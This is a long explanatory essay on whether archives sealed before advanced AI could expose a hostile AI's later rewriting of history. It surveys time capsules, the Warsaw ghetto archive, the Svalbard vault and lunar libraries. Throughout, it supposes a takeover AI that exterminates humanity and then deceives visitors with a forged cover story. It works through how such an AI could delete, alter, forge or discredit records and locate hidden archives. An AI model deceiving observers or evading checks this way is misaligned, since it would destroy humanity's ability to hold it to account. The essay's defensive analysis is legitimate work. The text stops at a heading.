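# Records of humanity made before advanced AI as a check on later rewriting of history

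## What a record would have to withstand

A pre-AI record of humanity is an account of human life that people make before any AI exists that could rewrite it. It could be an archive in a mine, a library on the Moon, a radio message to another star, or a digital collection whose date anyone can verify. The hope is that an observer, meaning whoever later tries to learn what humanity was, could compare the record with the account given by an AI that had come to control the Earth. People who build long-lasting archives today mostly have other purposes, such as helping the survivors of a catastrophe to rebuild, so their archives would not necessarily work as a check on an AI.

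In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, kills the few survivors with drones, and has robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, according to a passage quoted in the Des Moines paper Cityview. Suppose visitors from another civilization arrive some centuries later and ask the AI what the earlier inhabitants were like and what became of them. The AI could answer truthfully. But if it wants to trade with the visitors, or doesn't want them to think it dangerous, it might invent a cover story that humans were a violent species who killed one another in a biological war, and that it saved what it could. The visitors would struggle to disprove this, because the AI holds the brain scans, the libraries and the ruins.

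An account that people had fixed before the AI existed would be the only evidence that the AI had no chance to prepare. It would not have to be complete. Ordinary newspapers, court files and letters would show a species that fought wars and also ended them, and the AI would have to fit its story to thousands of such details. (Whether an AI that foresaw the comparison might spare humans for the sake of its reputation is a further question.)

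No design can make a record closed in 2026 show what an AI did in 2030. The visitors could use the record to reject a story in which humanity had dwindled to a few thousand people before any capable AI appeared, but not the story of the biological war, since a faithful record up to 2026 is compatible with a war in 2030.

Archive designers particularly want a record of the disaster itself, which an archive sealed beforehand would lack. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) singles out the chronology of the disaster as knowledge that later generations would need. In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, the existential-risk researchers Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a device on the Moon that would receive a news feed from Earth, perhaps 100 kilobytes a day, and bury its last disk when the transmissions stopped. They had other catastrophes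 in mind, reasoning that if a new civilization can arise on Earth at all, humans probably died out before building powerful AI. If an AI were the opponent, the feed would run through the networks that the AI is likely to control first, and the AI could write the final entries itself. A running record would cover later events than a sealed one, but an observer could trust it only up to the day when the AI was first able to tamper with the feed, and might be unable to tell which day that was.

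Little has been written on the question as a whole, but several groups have worked on related problems. Archivists worry about authenticity. *Call to Action CAP for LAMs* (2026), addressed to libraries, archives and museums, warns that generative AI can undermine their established ways of documenting where an item came from and whether it is genuine. Existential-risk researchers have designed archives to outlast humanity, and contributors to online forums have proposed timestamping large digital collections so that a superintelligence could not replace them unnoticed.

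### Who might be asking

Turchin and Denkenberger expect that a new technological civilization could appear in roughly 10,000 years if some humans survive the catastrophe. If none do, another animal lineage would need something like 100 million years to produce one. They also see a small chance that aliens will visit, possibly after the Earth has become lifeless. Their scenario leaves out other AIs, which also belong among the possible observers. These could be rivals built on Earth or systems from elsewhere that have dealings with the AI in control.

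Surviving humans could read the records' languages, and for a generation or two some would remember the time before advanced AI. But they would live where the AI is strongest, and might see only what it let them see. Another AI could do any calculation a check required, and might retain a lot of old human text from its training. Visitors from elsewhere would bring their own instruments, but would probably meet the AI before they found any archive.

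A new species on Earth would have to decipher everything with no prior knowledge. If an AI still controlled the planet, the species could evolve only if the AI allowed it. So either the AI would be gone by then and unable to tell its cover story in person, or it would have let the species evolve and could tell it the story directly.

### Four kinds of revision

Revision here means any act that leaves a later observer with a false account of the past. Governments and propagandists practised it long before AI. *AI is Coming for the Past, too* (Shapiro and Mattmann, 2024) collects cases that help distinguish its forms.

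A record would have to withstand deletion. After Slovenia became independent, it erased more than 18,000 people, mainly Roma and other ethnic non-Slovenes, from its registry of residents. In many cases it also destroyed their paper files, and people lost homes and pensions because nothing remained to show who they were.

Someone who alters a record keeps it but changes its contents. Stalin executed comrades he considered disloyal, then altered photographs to make it seem that these people had never existed.

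Forging adds a record of something that never happened. In 1903, a Russian newspaper published the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, supposedly the minutes of a Jewish conspiracy. Critics exposed it as a plagiarized fake in 1921, but Hamas still cited it in its founding covenant in 1988, so people can keep using a forgery long after it is exposed. AI makes forgery easier. The Los Angeles Times (2025) described a fabricated film of Gold Rush-era California, made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, that mixed Hollywood clichés with historical errors. An AI that could study the whole historical record would presumably make fewer errors. In Index on Censorship, a historian discussing Hindu-nationalist versions of India's past expects "massive forging" of documents to serve as proof.

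Discrediting a true record destroys belief in it without changing the record itself. Shapiro and Mattmann describe how this could happen unintentionally. Once new photographs and recordings routinely carry a watermark, an invisible label of origin, people will learn to distrust files without one, including every genuine photograph taken before then.

An AI could also deliberately discredit a genuine archive by slipping in one clumsy forgery for the observer to discover. In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts how to warn people away from a nuclear-waste site in New Mexico for 10,000 years. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports that one team insisted that every message be true, because people who found one part false might believe none of it. The team meant this as advice to honest senders,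 but an AI could exploit the same loss of trust.

An AI needs access to a record to delete or alter it, but it can forge a rival archive or cast doubt on the real one without that access. Keeping a record out of an AI's reach therefore protects it only against deletion and alteration.

### Three levels of reach

An AI's reach is the region in which it can both find things and physically change them. A disk buried under an unmarked field may be within range of an AI's machines and still be safe, because the AI does not know where to dig.

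At the lowest level of reach, an AI can rewrite what is on connected computers, including websites, databases and online archives. That is already a large share of the modern record. Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* contrasts bound journals in a library basement, which hardly change, with digital documents, which a single keystroke can alter. The Internet Archive stores its trillion saved webpages in the same electronic form as the originals. Paper and disconnected disks are outside the AI's direct reach, but they are not secure, since it could still pay or persuade people to burn them.

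An AI with machines all over the Earth can also empty libraries, open vaults and drill into mines. In *AI 2027*, drones find people hiding in bunkers and sailors in submarines. An AI that can do that can find most archives, especially those whose builders have published the location.

At the highest level, the AI can reach across the solar system and beyond. It can land on the Moon, dig up a library there and replace it with another. It cannot alter records it can't catch up with, such as a radio signal sent decades earlier.

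An AI's reach also grows. One that controls only data centres this year may control factories soon after, and rockets after that. A record would have to withstand the widest reach the AI achieves before the observer arrives. If the observer is a new species, the AI may have 100 million years to extend its reach.

### What the record has to do

Planners of nuclear-waste sites have listed requirements for messages to the far future, and their lists are a good place to start. The Sandia team that insisted on truthfulness judged its marker designs by whether they would last and whether people would recognize them, interpret them and be deterred by them. The US EPA's *Passive Institutional Controls*, on the same site, cites a task force that wanted messages to be detectable, durable, comprehensive and pitched at several levels of sophistication. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) wanted messages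 to stay "interpretable, meaningful, credible and usable", and concluded that no single mechanism could achieve this over all timescales.

These planners were designing against erosion, forgetfulness, vandals and drilling crews. None of those is trying to make posterity believe something false. With such an opponent added, the requirements come to six:

1. The record must survive until the observer comes.
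2. It must stay out of the AI's reach, or else betray any change the AI makes.
3. It must show its date, because an observer who cannot tell whether it is older than the AI cannot rule out that the AI wrote it.
4. The observer must be able to find it.
5. The observer must be able to read it.
6. The observer must have reason to believe it.

Some of these are harder than they look when there is an opponent. Both Sandia teams wanted to show the age of the site with a diagram of the sky, since the positions of the stars shift slowly over a 26,000-year cycle. Such a diagram is good evidence of the date only if everyone is honest, because anybody who can calculate where the stars stood in 2026 can carve the same diagram a thousand years later.

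Making the record easy to find is a harder problem, because it conflicts with keeping the record out of reach. Turchin and Denkenberger call the beacon the most important part of their proposed lunar archive, and suggest a geometric pattern of craters that points to the buried data. An AI that wanted to destroy the data could use the same pattern to locate it.

People may fail to understand a record even when nobody is interfering with it. The oldest known drawing, a set of crosshatched red triangles from a South African cave, has survived for 73,000 years, and nobody knows what its maker meant. People may also doubt a message that nobody has a motive to contradict, such as the New Mexico warnings. David Givens, an anthropologist who worked on them, asked in the Los Angeles Times (2006), "And even if we succeed, would the message be believed?"

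### Detecting a change without preventing it

A record can meet the second requirement by being either tamper-proof, meaning nobody can change it, or tamper-evident, meaning nobody can change it unnoticed. A wax seal makes a letter tamper-evident because a broken seal shows that somebody has opened the letter, even though the seal can't prevent it.

It is hard to think of any object on Earth that would be tamper-proof against an AI that could reach the whole planet. Making records tamper-evident, so that any interference shows, is a more modest aim and may be achievable. But an AI that could not fake a seal could still break every seal it found, and an observer would then know that someone had interfered without knowing what the records had said.

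A hash serves as the seal on a digital file. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, compares the hash to a fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces a string of 64 characters. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) shows that the SHA-256 hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of the text "2" begins d4735e3a. The two inputs differ by one character, but their hashes have no visible relation. The same would be true of two copies of an encyclopedia that differed by one comma. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation and get the same hash.

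Suppose a librarian in 2026 computes the hash of a newspaper's entire archive and engraves the 64 characters somewhere the AI cannot reach. Centuries later, the AI gives an observer the archive with a few issues rewritten. The observer computes the hash, gets a different string, and knows that this is not the file the librarian had. To identify which issues changed, the observer would need a separate hash for each issue. A match would show only that the file is the same, not that the newspaper's reporters got their facts right.

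To pass the check, the AI would need a different file with the same hash as the original, which cryptographers call a second preimage. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible outputs, and a forger who can only guess needs roughly that many tries. *Blockchain Technology Overview* puts the speed of the whole Bitcoin network in 2015 at 300 quadrillion hashes a second. At that speed, guessing would take around 10<sup>52</sup> years. A mathematical weakness in the function could shorten the search enormously, which is a concern because the AI may be better at mathematics than any human.

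If the AI can change the engraving, it has an easier way to pass the check. It can replace the old hash with one computed from the rewritten archive. Hashing means that only one line of text has to be protected, instead of a whole library, but that line still needs an anchor, a public or inaccessible place where nobody can change it. If the hash is also meant to be a timestamp, evidence that the file existed no later than a particular date, the observer needs an independent way of knowing when the line was put there.

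## Buried and sealed archives on Earth

Publishers keep reprinting, editing and translating texts in circulation, and whoever controls those steps can gradually change what the texts say. These changes don't affect a copy sealed in a buried archive, as long as people leave the archive alone. Anyone who later opens it can compare the two versions and list the differences.

This works only if the observer can find the archive, and if nobody has got at it in the meantime.

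### Two time capsules, a salt mine and an Arctic vault

Thornwell Jacobs, the president of Oglethorpe University in Atlanta, planned his Crypt of Civilization in the 1930s after noticing how little accurate information had survived about the ancient world. His staff turned a former swimming pool under a campus building into a stone-roofed chamber and stocked it with more than 640,000 pages of microfilm, as well as newsreels, voice recordings and household objects. They welded the steel door shut in May 1940, with instructions not to open it until 8113. According to Oglethorpe University's *Crypt of Civilization*, the archivist expected the cellulose acetate film to last six centuries in its airtight containers, about a tenth of the time until the opening date, so he added a duplicate on thin metal film. The door is still sealed, and visitors can see it.

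The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse took up the idea for the 1939 New York World's Fair. In September 1938 it lowered a torpedo-shaped tube, seven and a half feet long, fifty feet into the swampy ground of the fair site, for people to dig up in 6939. The shell is a copper alloy, and its glass lining holds nitrogen to keep the contents from decaying. By Westinghouse's count, the capsule holds more than 22,000 pages of microfilmed text, over ten million words, and about 35 everyday articles such as an alarm clock and a woman's hat. The company added a second capsule in 1965, and a granite stone now marks the spot, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

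Westinghouse's *The Book of Record of the Time Capsule of Cupaloy* (1938), a guide for the capsule's finders, gives the shell a life of 5,000 years. But the microfilm inside is acetate, which the Crypt's archivist expected to last six centuries. If he was right, people in 6939 could open an intact capsule and find most of its contents unreadable. The only ordinary printed books in it are the Bible and a copy of the guide.

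In 2012 the Austrian ceramicist Martin Kunze started Memory of Mankind, which prints text and pictures on ceramic tablets and stores them in an ancient salt mine at Hallstatt. A tablet 20 centimetres square can hold five million characters, or about five 400-page books, and a reader needs only a 10x magnifier, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world's knowledge for future generations*. The salt creeps inward about as fast as fingernails grow and will eventually close the chamber. Memory of Mankind promises protection for at least a million years in *What is MOM*, but refers to hundreds of thousands of years on its German home page.

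Kunze has made hundreds of tablets, a small archive compared with the other three. When the reporter Rebekah Dare Guin visited, five years into the project, they stood in boxes in an alcove of the mine. New material still arrives. The Mauthausen Memorial's *Memory of Mankind* announced that it would deposit the names of all the known dead of the Mauthausen concentration camp in June 2025. A daily selection of editorials from major newspapers in every country would be the most useful part for checking a cover story, but Memory of Mankind describes that collection as still under construction.

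Of the four projects, Kunze's has the rationale closest to the worry that AI could rewrite history. He told Guin that energy costs will force people to let algorithms decide which data to delete, so that "the picture our grandchildren have of our time will be created by machines". He was describing thoughtless deletion rather than an attempt to deceive.

The Arctic World Archive occupies part of a disused coal mine on the Norwegian island group of Svalbard, where the permafrost would keep it below freezing even if the power failed. It stores data on photographic film, silver halide on polyester, made by the Norwegian company Piql. GitHub (2020), a company that hosts much of the world's open-source software, took a snapshot of every active public project on its site on February 2, 2020, and had Piql write the 21 terabytes onto 186 reels. GitHub's *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure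 doomed* describes the later addition of the full text of Wikipedia, which is probably more valuable than the code to an observer curious about human history. New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive* reports that Piql's own ageing tests suggest the film could last up to 1,000 years. History of Information's *The Arctic World Archive Intends to Preserve Digital Data on Piql Film* gives a more cautious figure of at least 500. The Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* (2026) reports that more than 25 organizations, including UNESCO, contributed to its largest deposit so far on February 28, 2026.

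Whether these lifetimes are long enough depends on who will read the archives. Surviving humans or a rival AI might come within decades, and all four archives should last that long. Turchin and Denkenberger allow 10,000 years for survivors to rebuild a civilization, and by then both kinds of film would have decayed. The ceramic might still be legible, but they allow 100 million years for a new species to appear, which is a hundred times the longest lifetime Memory of Mankind claims.

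A sealed archive also preserves the mood of the time when it was sealed. One of the last objects to go into the Crypt was a steel newspaper plate full of war news, and Jacobs told the people of 8113 that "The world is engaged in burying our civilization forever". Someone who opened only the Crypt might find it believable that humanity had wiped itself out in a war. An AI using that as a cover story might prefer to leave the Crypt in place, because its contents would support the story.

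The designers planned for human intruders, mostly by making a break-in unprofitable. Jacobs left out gold and jewels. Westinghouse calculated that digging up its capsule would cost many times what a thief could get for the contents. Kunze likes clay because it is cheap, and thinks information is lost once people value the material more than what is written on it. These precautions are sensible against thieves, but an AI protecting a cover story would target the information itself, so cheap materials would not deter it.

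### Hiding an archive from a murderous power

The historian Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues in the Warsaw Ghetto compiled an archive while the German occupiers were trying to kill them. About sixty people secretly gathered documents on the life and destruction of the ghetto's Jews. They called the archive Oyneg Shabes, "enjoyment of the Sabbath", because they met on Saturday afternoons.

They hid it in three parts. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, on August 3, 1942, during the mass deportations, the teacher Israel Lichtensztajn and two of his former students buried the first part in ten tin boxes under the former school at 68 Nowolipki Street where he had taught. In February 1943 Ringelblum and Lichtensztajn buried the second part in two large milk cans beneath the same building. The third part was buried in a cylindrical metal box under a building on Świętojerska Street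 in April 1943, on the eve of the ghetto uprising.

Only three of the sixty survived the war, according to the Jewish Historical Institute. One of them, Rachel Auerbach, said, "We had more luck saving documents than we had in saving people." She and the other two survivors, Hersh and Bluma Wasser, led searchers to the site, according to the National WWII Museum's *Emanuel Ringelblum and the Oyneg Shabes Archive*. The party searched the rubble of the ghetto and dug out the ten boxes in September 1946. Construction workers found the milk cans by accident in December 1950.

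Nobody has found the third part of the archive, despite renewed searching in the late twentieth century, according to Yad Vashem's *Oneg Shabbat Archive*. Glinter, in *Weekly Reader*, thinks it was probably destroyed. The two recovered parts contain about 6,000 documents, totaling about 35,000 pages.

A small group used tin boxes and milk cans to preserve most of its evidence from a state that murdered nearly all of its members. If the three survivors had died too, the boxes would only have been found by chance, as the cans were. The cans lay under a building the searchers already knew about, but were found four years after the boxes. The Germans had reduced the ghetto to rubble, which hampered the search whether or not they knew anything was hidden there.

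An archive would be harder to hide from an AI than from the German occupiers in at least two respects. The occupation ended, and the survivors could then dig openly. An AI might remain in control indefinitely, and anyone who went to retrieve an archive would reveal its location. The murdered archivists also could not tell the Germans where the archive was buried, but in *AI 2027* the AI scans its victims' brains. If it could read memories from the scans, it could learn where an archive was even after everyone who hid it had died.

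### Comparing a sealed copy with a thousand years of copying

The Dead Sea Scrolls are the best-known case of checking a circulating text against copies that had been out of reach. They come from caves at Qumran and are about two thousand years old. Modern Hebrew Bibles follow the traditional version, the Masoretic Text. The manuscripts scholars use for it, such as the Leningrad Codex, are about a thousand years younger than the scrolls. The scribes who copied the text in between had no access to the caves, so they could not have altered the scrolls to match their own version.

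The Great Isaiah Scroll is the most useful scroll for the comparison. It is the only complete biblical scroll from the caves and contains all 66 chapters of Isaiah, according to the Interpreter Foundation's *The Great Isaiah Scroll (1QIsaA)*. PaleoJudaica's *More on the Great Isaiah Scroll display in the Israel Museum* (2026) quotes a figure of approximately 95–98% agreement with the Masoretic Text from a review of a recent exhibition. The review describes most of the differences as spelling or minor grammar.

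The Text and Canon Institute, however, reports thousands of differences between the scroll and the Leningrad codex. Most are minor, but they are enough for Emanuel Tov, a leading scholar of the scrolls, to class the scroll as "non-aligned", meaning that it does not follow the Masoretic Text closely. *The Great Isaiah Scroll*, an introduction to the text that circulates online, counts well over 2,600 variants, ranging from single letters to whole verses. These descriptions are compatible because Isaiah is a long book, and a scribe can spell thousands of words differently without changing what it says.

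Where the two copies differ, the older one is often wrong. Schiffman (1994), in *The Isaiah Texts*, notes that the scroll contains many "modernizations", words and forms current when the scribe copied the book rather than when it was composed. In some places, therefore, the medieval manuscript keeps older language than the scroll. PaleoJudaica avoids the terms "additions" and "deletions" for this reason, since they prejudge which reading came first. The Bible scholar Rezetko, quoted on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2026), finds that the better reading is sometimes in the Masoretic Text, sometimes in the scroll, and sometimes in another manuscript. He adds that no single scroll can represent all the others, because some biblical scrolls from Qumran resemble the Masoretic Text and others do not.

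An observer comparing a sealed archive with an AI's version of the same documents would find some innocent differences, because newspapers change between editions and encyclopedias between revisions. An AI could hide a deliberate change among these differences, or use them to explain the change if someone caught it. If the archive held several editions of the same work, the observer could see how much they varied before the sealing, and would have better grounds to suspect a difference outside that range. Exact digital copies help even more. Software does not modernize spelling as it copies, so if two files that should be identical differ, the cause must be something other than the small changes scribes make when copying by hand.

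The scrolls also show that a sealed copy can support the circulating version. Medieval scribes had transmitted Isaiah very well, but nobody could have demonstrated that without an early copy. An AI that had kept honest records would likewise benefit from an intact archive, which could help show that its records were accurate.

### The conflict between hiding and being found

Westinghouse publicised its capsule's location so that people could find it later. It printed 3,650 copies of the Book of Record and sent them to libraries, museums, monasteries, lamaseries and temples. The book gives the capsule's latitude and longitude to a thousandth of a second of arc, which in latitude is about three centimetres on the ground. It also contains instructions for building a coil that detects buried metal, and a request that readers translate the text into new languages as they arise. These measures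 would help an archaeologist in 6939, but the book is also free to read online, so any AI trained on public text is likely to have learned the location already. The same is true of the Crypt, the Arctic vault and the Hallstatt mine, whose owners advertise them.

The Ringelblum group kept its locations secret, so someone who knew them had to survive to reveal them. People could avoid relying on a survivor by burying an archive and leaving no record of where, but then it would be found only by chance, as the scrolls in the caves were. On a planet run by an AI, the AI would do the most digging and so would be the most likely to find the archive.

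Kunze has tried to find something in between. Everyone who takes part in Memory of Mankind receives a small ceramic token with a map that locates the archive by coastlines, the outline of the lake at Hallstatt and the distances between mountains. More tokens will be buried at strategic places around the world. According to Memory of Mankind's *Every 50 years*, holders are supposed to pass their tokens down through their families and, starting in 2070, meet every 50 years to consider whether people still know about the archive.

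The map is cryptic on purpose. Kunze does not want a society that could not understand the archive to stumble on it. Memory of Mankind's *How can MOM ever be discovered in the future* lists what finders would have to know:

- They need enough geology to reconstruct the old coastline and the shape of the lake, both of which will have changed.
- They need coordinates as accurate as those from satellites. Earlier land surveys were off by some 10 kilometres between Hallstatt and the map's reference point on the Norwegian coast.
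- They need seismic instruments that can pick out the box-shaped archive within the salt.
- They need thermoluminescence dating, which measures how long ago a ceramic was last in a kiln, to work out which period's coastline the map shows.

Jennifer Gates-Foster, an archaeologist whom Guin interviewed, doubts that even an advanced society would manage it. She expects "a bunch of very confused archaeologists in the future".

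The puzzle is poorly suited to protecting the archive from an AI, because it keeps out people who know too little and an AI would probably solve it before anyone else. The AI would not need a token, since the project's website names the mine.

Scattering the tokens still makes the archive harder to hide. An AI that wanted nobody to go looking at Hallstatt would have to find every palm-sized disc, and Kunze hopes there will eventually be thousands. Any token it missed could lead someone to the mine, where an empty chamber would at least suggest that somebody had removed something.

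A clever AI could therefore fill the chamber with forged tablets rather than leave it empty. Every genuine token would then direct observers to the forgeries and make them more credible. The observers could try to date the tablets as well as the tokens, but thermoluminescence dates are typically uncertain by several percent of the age, so after a thousand years they could not distinguish a tablet fired in 2025 from one fired in 2045. An AI could also fake the age, because the method measures the radiation dose a ceramic has absorbed since firing, and a machine can supply that dose in an afternoon.

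### What the archives withstand at each level of reach

An AI that controls only connected computers cannot alter film in a mine or ceramic in a salt chamber. If it rewrote Wikipedia, the reels on Svalbard would still have the old text. But it might be able to interfere when someone read them. According to GitHub, most of its data is on the film as compressed QR codes, which are square patterns of dots that a camera can scan, and every reel has a guide that people can read unaided. The guide covers how to recover the data, but the finder still needs a computer to do it. If the AI controlled that computer, it could change the text before it appeared on the screen.

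Records that people can read through a lens, such as Memory of Mankind's tablets, avoid this. The Crypt contains a hand magnifier for its microfilm in case there is no electricity in 8113. An AI with this level of reach could still work through people, for example by forging a letter from the university's trustees ordering the Crypt open, or by paying for an excavation in the New York park where the Westinghouse capsule is buried.

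An AI with machines all over the Earth could open all four archives. The 250 metres of mountain above the Arctic vault may shield it from bombs, but people dug into it and an AI's machines could too. The seals would not reveal the tampering either. Westinghouse had three official witnesses watch the packing and enclosed a checklist with their signatures, which is good evidence against tampering by people. But the company also published the exact alloy, the dimensions and an inventory. An AI could use these to build a second capsule, copy the signatures, and put in microfilm with a few pages changed.

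At this level, an archive has much chance only if the AI does not know where it is, and only until the AI searches systematically. Westinghouse chose metal partly because it is easy to detect. Anyone hiding an archive from an AI would want something hard to detect, perhaps loose ceramic tablets in ordinary rubble, which instruments would have trouble telling from broken crockery. Kunze got the idea for his project from a book about a world without people, and concluded that the most widespread writing we leave behind will be the marks on steel cooking pots and the backs of bathroom tiles. Removing all of these marks would be much harder for an AI than emptying a vault, but an observer could learn little from them except that many people once existed and had kitchens and bathrooms.

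Rockets would add little to what an AI could do to a buried archive, though they would matter a great deal for one on the Moon. The greater threat on Earth is the time an AI would have to search. Builders found the Warsaw milk cans by chance after less than eight years. An AI waiting for a new species to evolve could survey the same ground thousands of times, with better instruments each time.

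## Archives on the Moon and in space

An AI with digging machines could empty the Arctic vault or the salt mine at Hallstatt. It would also need a rocket and a lander to empty an archive on the Moon. The Arch Mission Foundation, a nonprofit that adds small libraries to other people's spacecraft, has already put at least three archives there.

### Pages etched in nickel

The foundation's usual medium is nanofiche, a thin sheet of nickel covered with microscopic pictures of pages. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Nanofiche*, a laser writes the pages onto glass, and the manufacturer then grows nickel over the glass to copy the pattern. Each letter is about a micron across, the size of a bacterium, and a square centimetre holds 2,000 pages of text. A finder needs a good microscope to read the pages but, as with Memory of Mankind's ceramic tablets, does not need a computer.

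Only a small part of each library can be read with just a microscope. The one that flew on the Israeli lander Beresheet in 2019 is a 100-gram stack of 25 nickel discs that looks like a DVD. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library I (SpaceIL, 2019)*, the top disc has 1,500 pages legible at 100 times magnification, and the next three have 20,000 pages each, legible at 1,000 times. These pages teach words through pictures and explain the file formats on the other 21 discs, which hold digital data, including the English Wikipedia and tens of thousands of books. The foundation counts 30 million pages in all, so a finder with only a microscope could read about one page in 500.

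Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April 2019. The foundation believes that the library survived, based on its advisers' study of pictures of the site from a NASA orbiter. This is an educated guess, because the pictures cannot show anything as small as a DVD.

A second library left Earth in January 2024 on Astrobotic's Peregrine lander. Astrobotic says the library had more than 60 million pages. The lander's propulsion failed soon after launch, and it never attempted a landing. The library may be at the bottom of the South Pacific, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Featured Content*. Peregrine's cargo list also included a lunar edition of Memory of Mankind.

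The American lander Odysseus reached the Moon on February 22, 2024, carrying 16 more layers of nickel. It tipped over on landing, but that hardly matters for a stack of metal sheets.

On March 2, 2025, the Blue Ghost lander touched down upright on the Moon, carrying a hand-sized golden pyramid that contains the English Wikipedia encoded in DNA. The Arch Mission Foundation promises in *The Pyramid Library (Firefly, 2025)* that the archive will last for "geologic timescales". This is doubtful for the DNA, because Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that biological samples would have to stay below −196°C to last 100 million years. Blue Ghost landed on Mare Crisium, a sunlit plain, and the Moon is that cold only in permanently shadowed craters near its poles.

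The next archive, the Galactic Library to Preserve Humanity, is on the payload list of Griffin-1, a lander bound for Nobile Crater near the south pole. Griffin-1 had not flown by mid-November 2026. It was in Pittsburgh for final assembly, with a launch target of late 2026, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). The date may slip. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that a NASA official's slides in October gave January 2027 as the earliest date, although the lander's owner, Voyager Technologies, was still announcing late 2026 in November, as sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026) points out. (The company has no connection with the Voyager probes discussed below.)

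Some of what the Arch Mission Foundation has sent into space would not help against a cover story. Its first library, which SpaceX launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018, contains Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy, a work of fiction about the fall of a galactic empire. The foundation expects the disc to stay in orbit for 30 million years, according to *Our Missions*.

### How long the nickel would last

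The Arch Mission Foundation's estimates of how long its archives will last differ by a factor of a hundred. Its page on nanofiche gives 50 million years or longer on the lunar surface, depending on the protection, and billions of years in open space. *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* gives up to 5 billion years for the foundation's library on the Odysseus lander. In the only laboratory test the foundation cites, which lasted 65 hours, Los Alamos National Laboratory heated engraved nickel to about 300°C and saw no degradation under an electron microscope. The result suggests that the nickel can withstand heat, but the main danger on the Moon is dust and small meteorites, which hit at many kilometres a second because there is no air to stop them.

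Turchin and Denkenberger cite a minimum erosion rate for the lunar surface of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres per million years. The Beresheet discs are each 40 microns thick, so the stack of 25 is one millimetre thick. If it lay in the open and eroded as fast as lunar soil, it would be gone in 2.5 to 5 million years. Metal is tougher than soil, and *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017), a technical study of spacecraft that carry written messages, cites an average erosion rate of 22 microns per million years for iron meteorites in the solar system. At that rate the stack would last about 45 million years, close to the foundation's lower figure.

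The writing would disappear long before the metal did. An exposed sheet losing 22 microns per million years loses its first micron in about 45,000 years, and the letters are only a micron across. The damage would come as scattered pits, so some pages would outlast others, and the housings around the libraries will take the damage first. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect small meteorites to destroy any lander on the surface within about 10 million years, which is a more believable limit for these libraries than 5 billion. That is ample time for human survivors to find them, but far too little for a new species to evolve and do so.

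### Burying an archive and marking the place

Turchin and Denkenberger chose the Moon with the new species in mind, because its surface changes so little. On Earth, erosion and plate tectonics would remove most traces of humanity in the time available. Mars has weather, and its moon Phobos will crash into it in 30 to 50 million years. Shackleton crater, at the Moon's south pole, has survived with little damage for about three billion years.

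They estimate the danger to a lander from the rate at which one-kilogram meteorites reach the Earth, around 210,000 a year. That is one per square kilometre every 2,500 years, or one every 25 million years on a square ten metres on a side. They assume a similar rate for the Moon, where each such meteorite would strike with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. The crater would be only a metre wide, but flying debris could wreck a lander nearby, so their estimate for a lander is shorter than 25 million years.

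Burying the archive under one or two metres of lunar soil should keep off dust, block most radiation and steady the temperature. A Soviet probe drilled to two metres in the 1970s, so that depth is within reach. Several metres should also protect a small capsule from one-kilogram meteorites, and proponents think digital storage at that depth could last hundreds of millions of years almost anywhere on the Moon. The estimates are rough, and proponents call for more research on how deep to go, but the margin is wide. Even at 0.4 millimetres per million years, erosion would remove only four centimetres of soil in 100 million years.

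A buried archive needs a beacon, and the beacon's size determines who can see it. For a new civilization to notice a pattern of craters through a one-metre telescope on Earth, each crater would have to be about 500 metres across, which would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tons. One-ton projectiles could cheaply make craters of 5 to 10 metres, but Turchin and Denkenberger accept that nobody would see those until spaceflight had resumed. If the only threat to the archive is the passage of time, this just delays its discovery. But an AI already flying spacecraft around the Moon could see the small craters long before anyone on Earth could.

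Without a beacon, objects on the Moon can be hard to find. One rocket stage that the Apollo programme deliberately crashed there left a crater about 40 metres wide, which nobody located until 2016. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest some cheap archive sites that would also be good hiding places, including scientific boreholes, into which coin-sized discs could be dropped, and the hundreds of pits where old lava tunnels have collapsed. An AI might not find a disc in one of those pits for a long time if no record on Earth identified the pit. They also suggest the cheap option of putting a disc inside the leg of every lander, which would provide many copies but little concealment, because a lander is a large metal object at a published location.

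Tracks in the lunar soil could also reveal tampering with an archive on the Moon. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a claim that the astronauts' footprints will last for millions of years, and the tracks of a machine that came to dig up an archive should last about as long. An observer who found fresh-looking tracks leading to an archive would have reason to distrust it. But the AI could smooth over its tracks, or mine the area so thoroughly that tracks near the archive would no longer suggest tampering.

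### A backup with a link to Earth

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* proposes a data store at a lunar base, without the deep hole or the beacon, for settlers already living there when disaster strikes the Earth. They would know where it was, and people or robots could replace its parts as they aged, so nothing in it would have to last a million years. Lasers on Earth would keep it up to date with books, research papers, films and satellite images. NASA has already achieved a data rate high enough to send all the new literature. Under the proposal, curators would include wars and neglected dangers as well as achievements, and would collect knowledge from groups that existing databases underrepresent.

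This would be a much better account of humanity than a nickel disc completed in 2019, but it would also be the easiest lunar archive for an AI to corrupt. The AI could falsify the updates, as it could with Turchin and Denkenberger's news feed. If it broke into the store itself, it might also overwrite older entries without needing a rocket. The builders could prevent overwriting by putting each year's data on a disc that nobody can rewrite and burying it.

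Both plans are designed to withstand accidents and decay. The 2022 proposal comes closest to considering an enemy when it suggests that countries share the project to make it less vulnerable in a war between great powers. Sharing would give governments a reason to spare it, but would give no such reason to an AI that wanted to protect a cover story.

### The Golden Record and its clock

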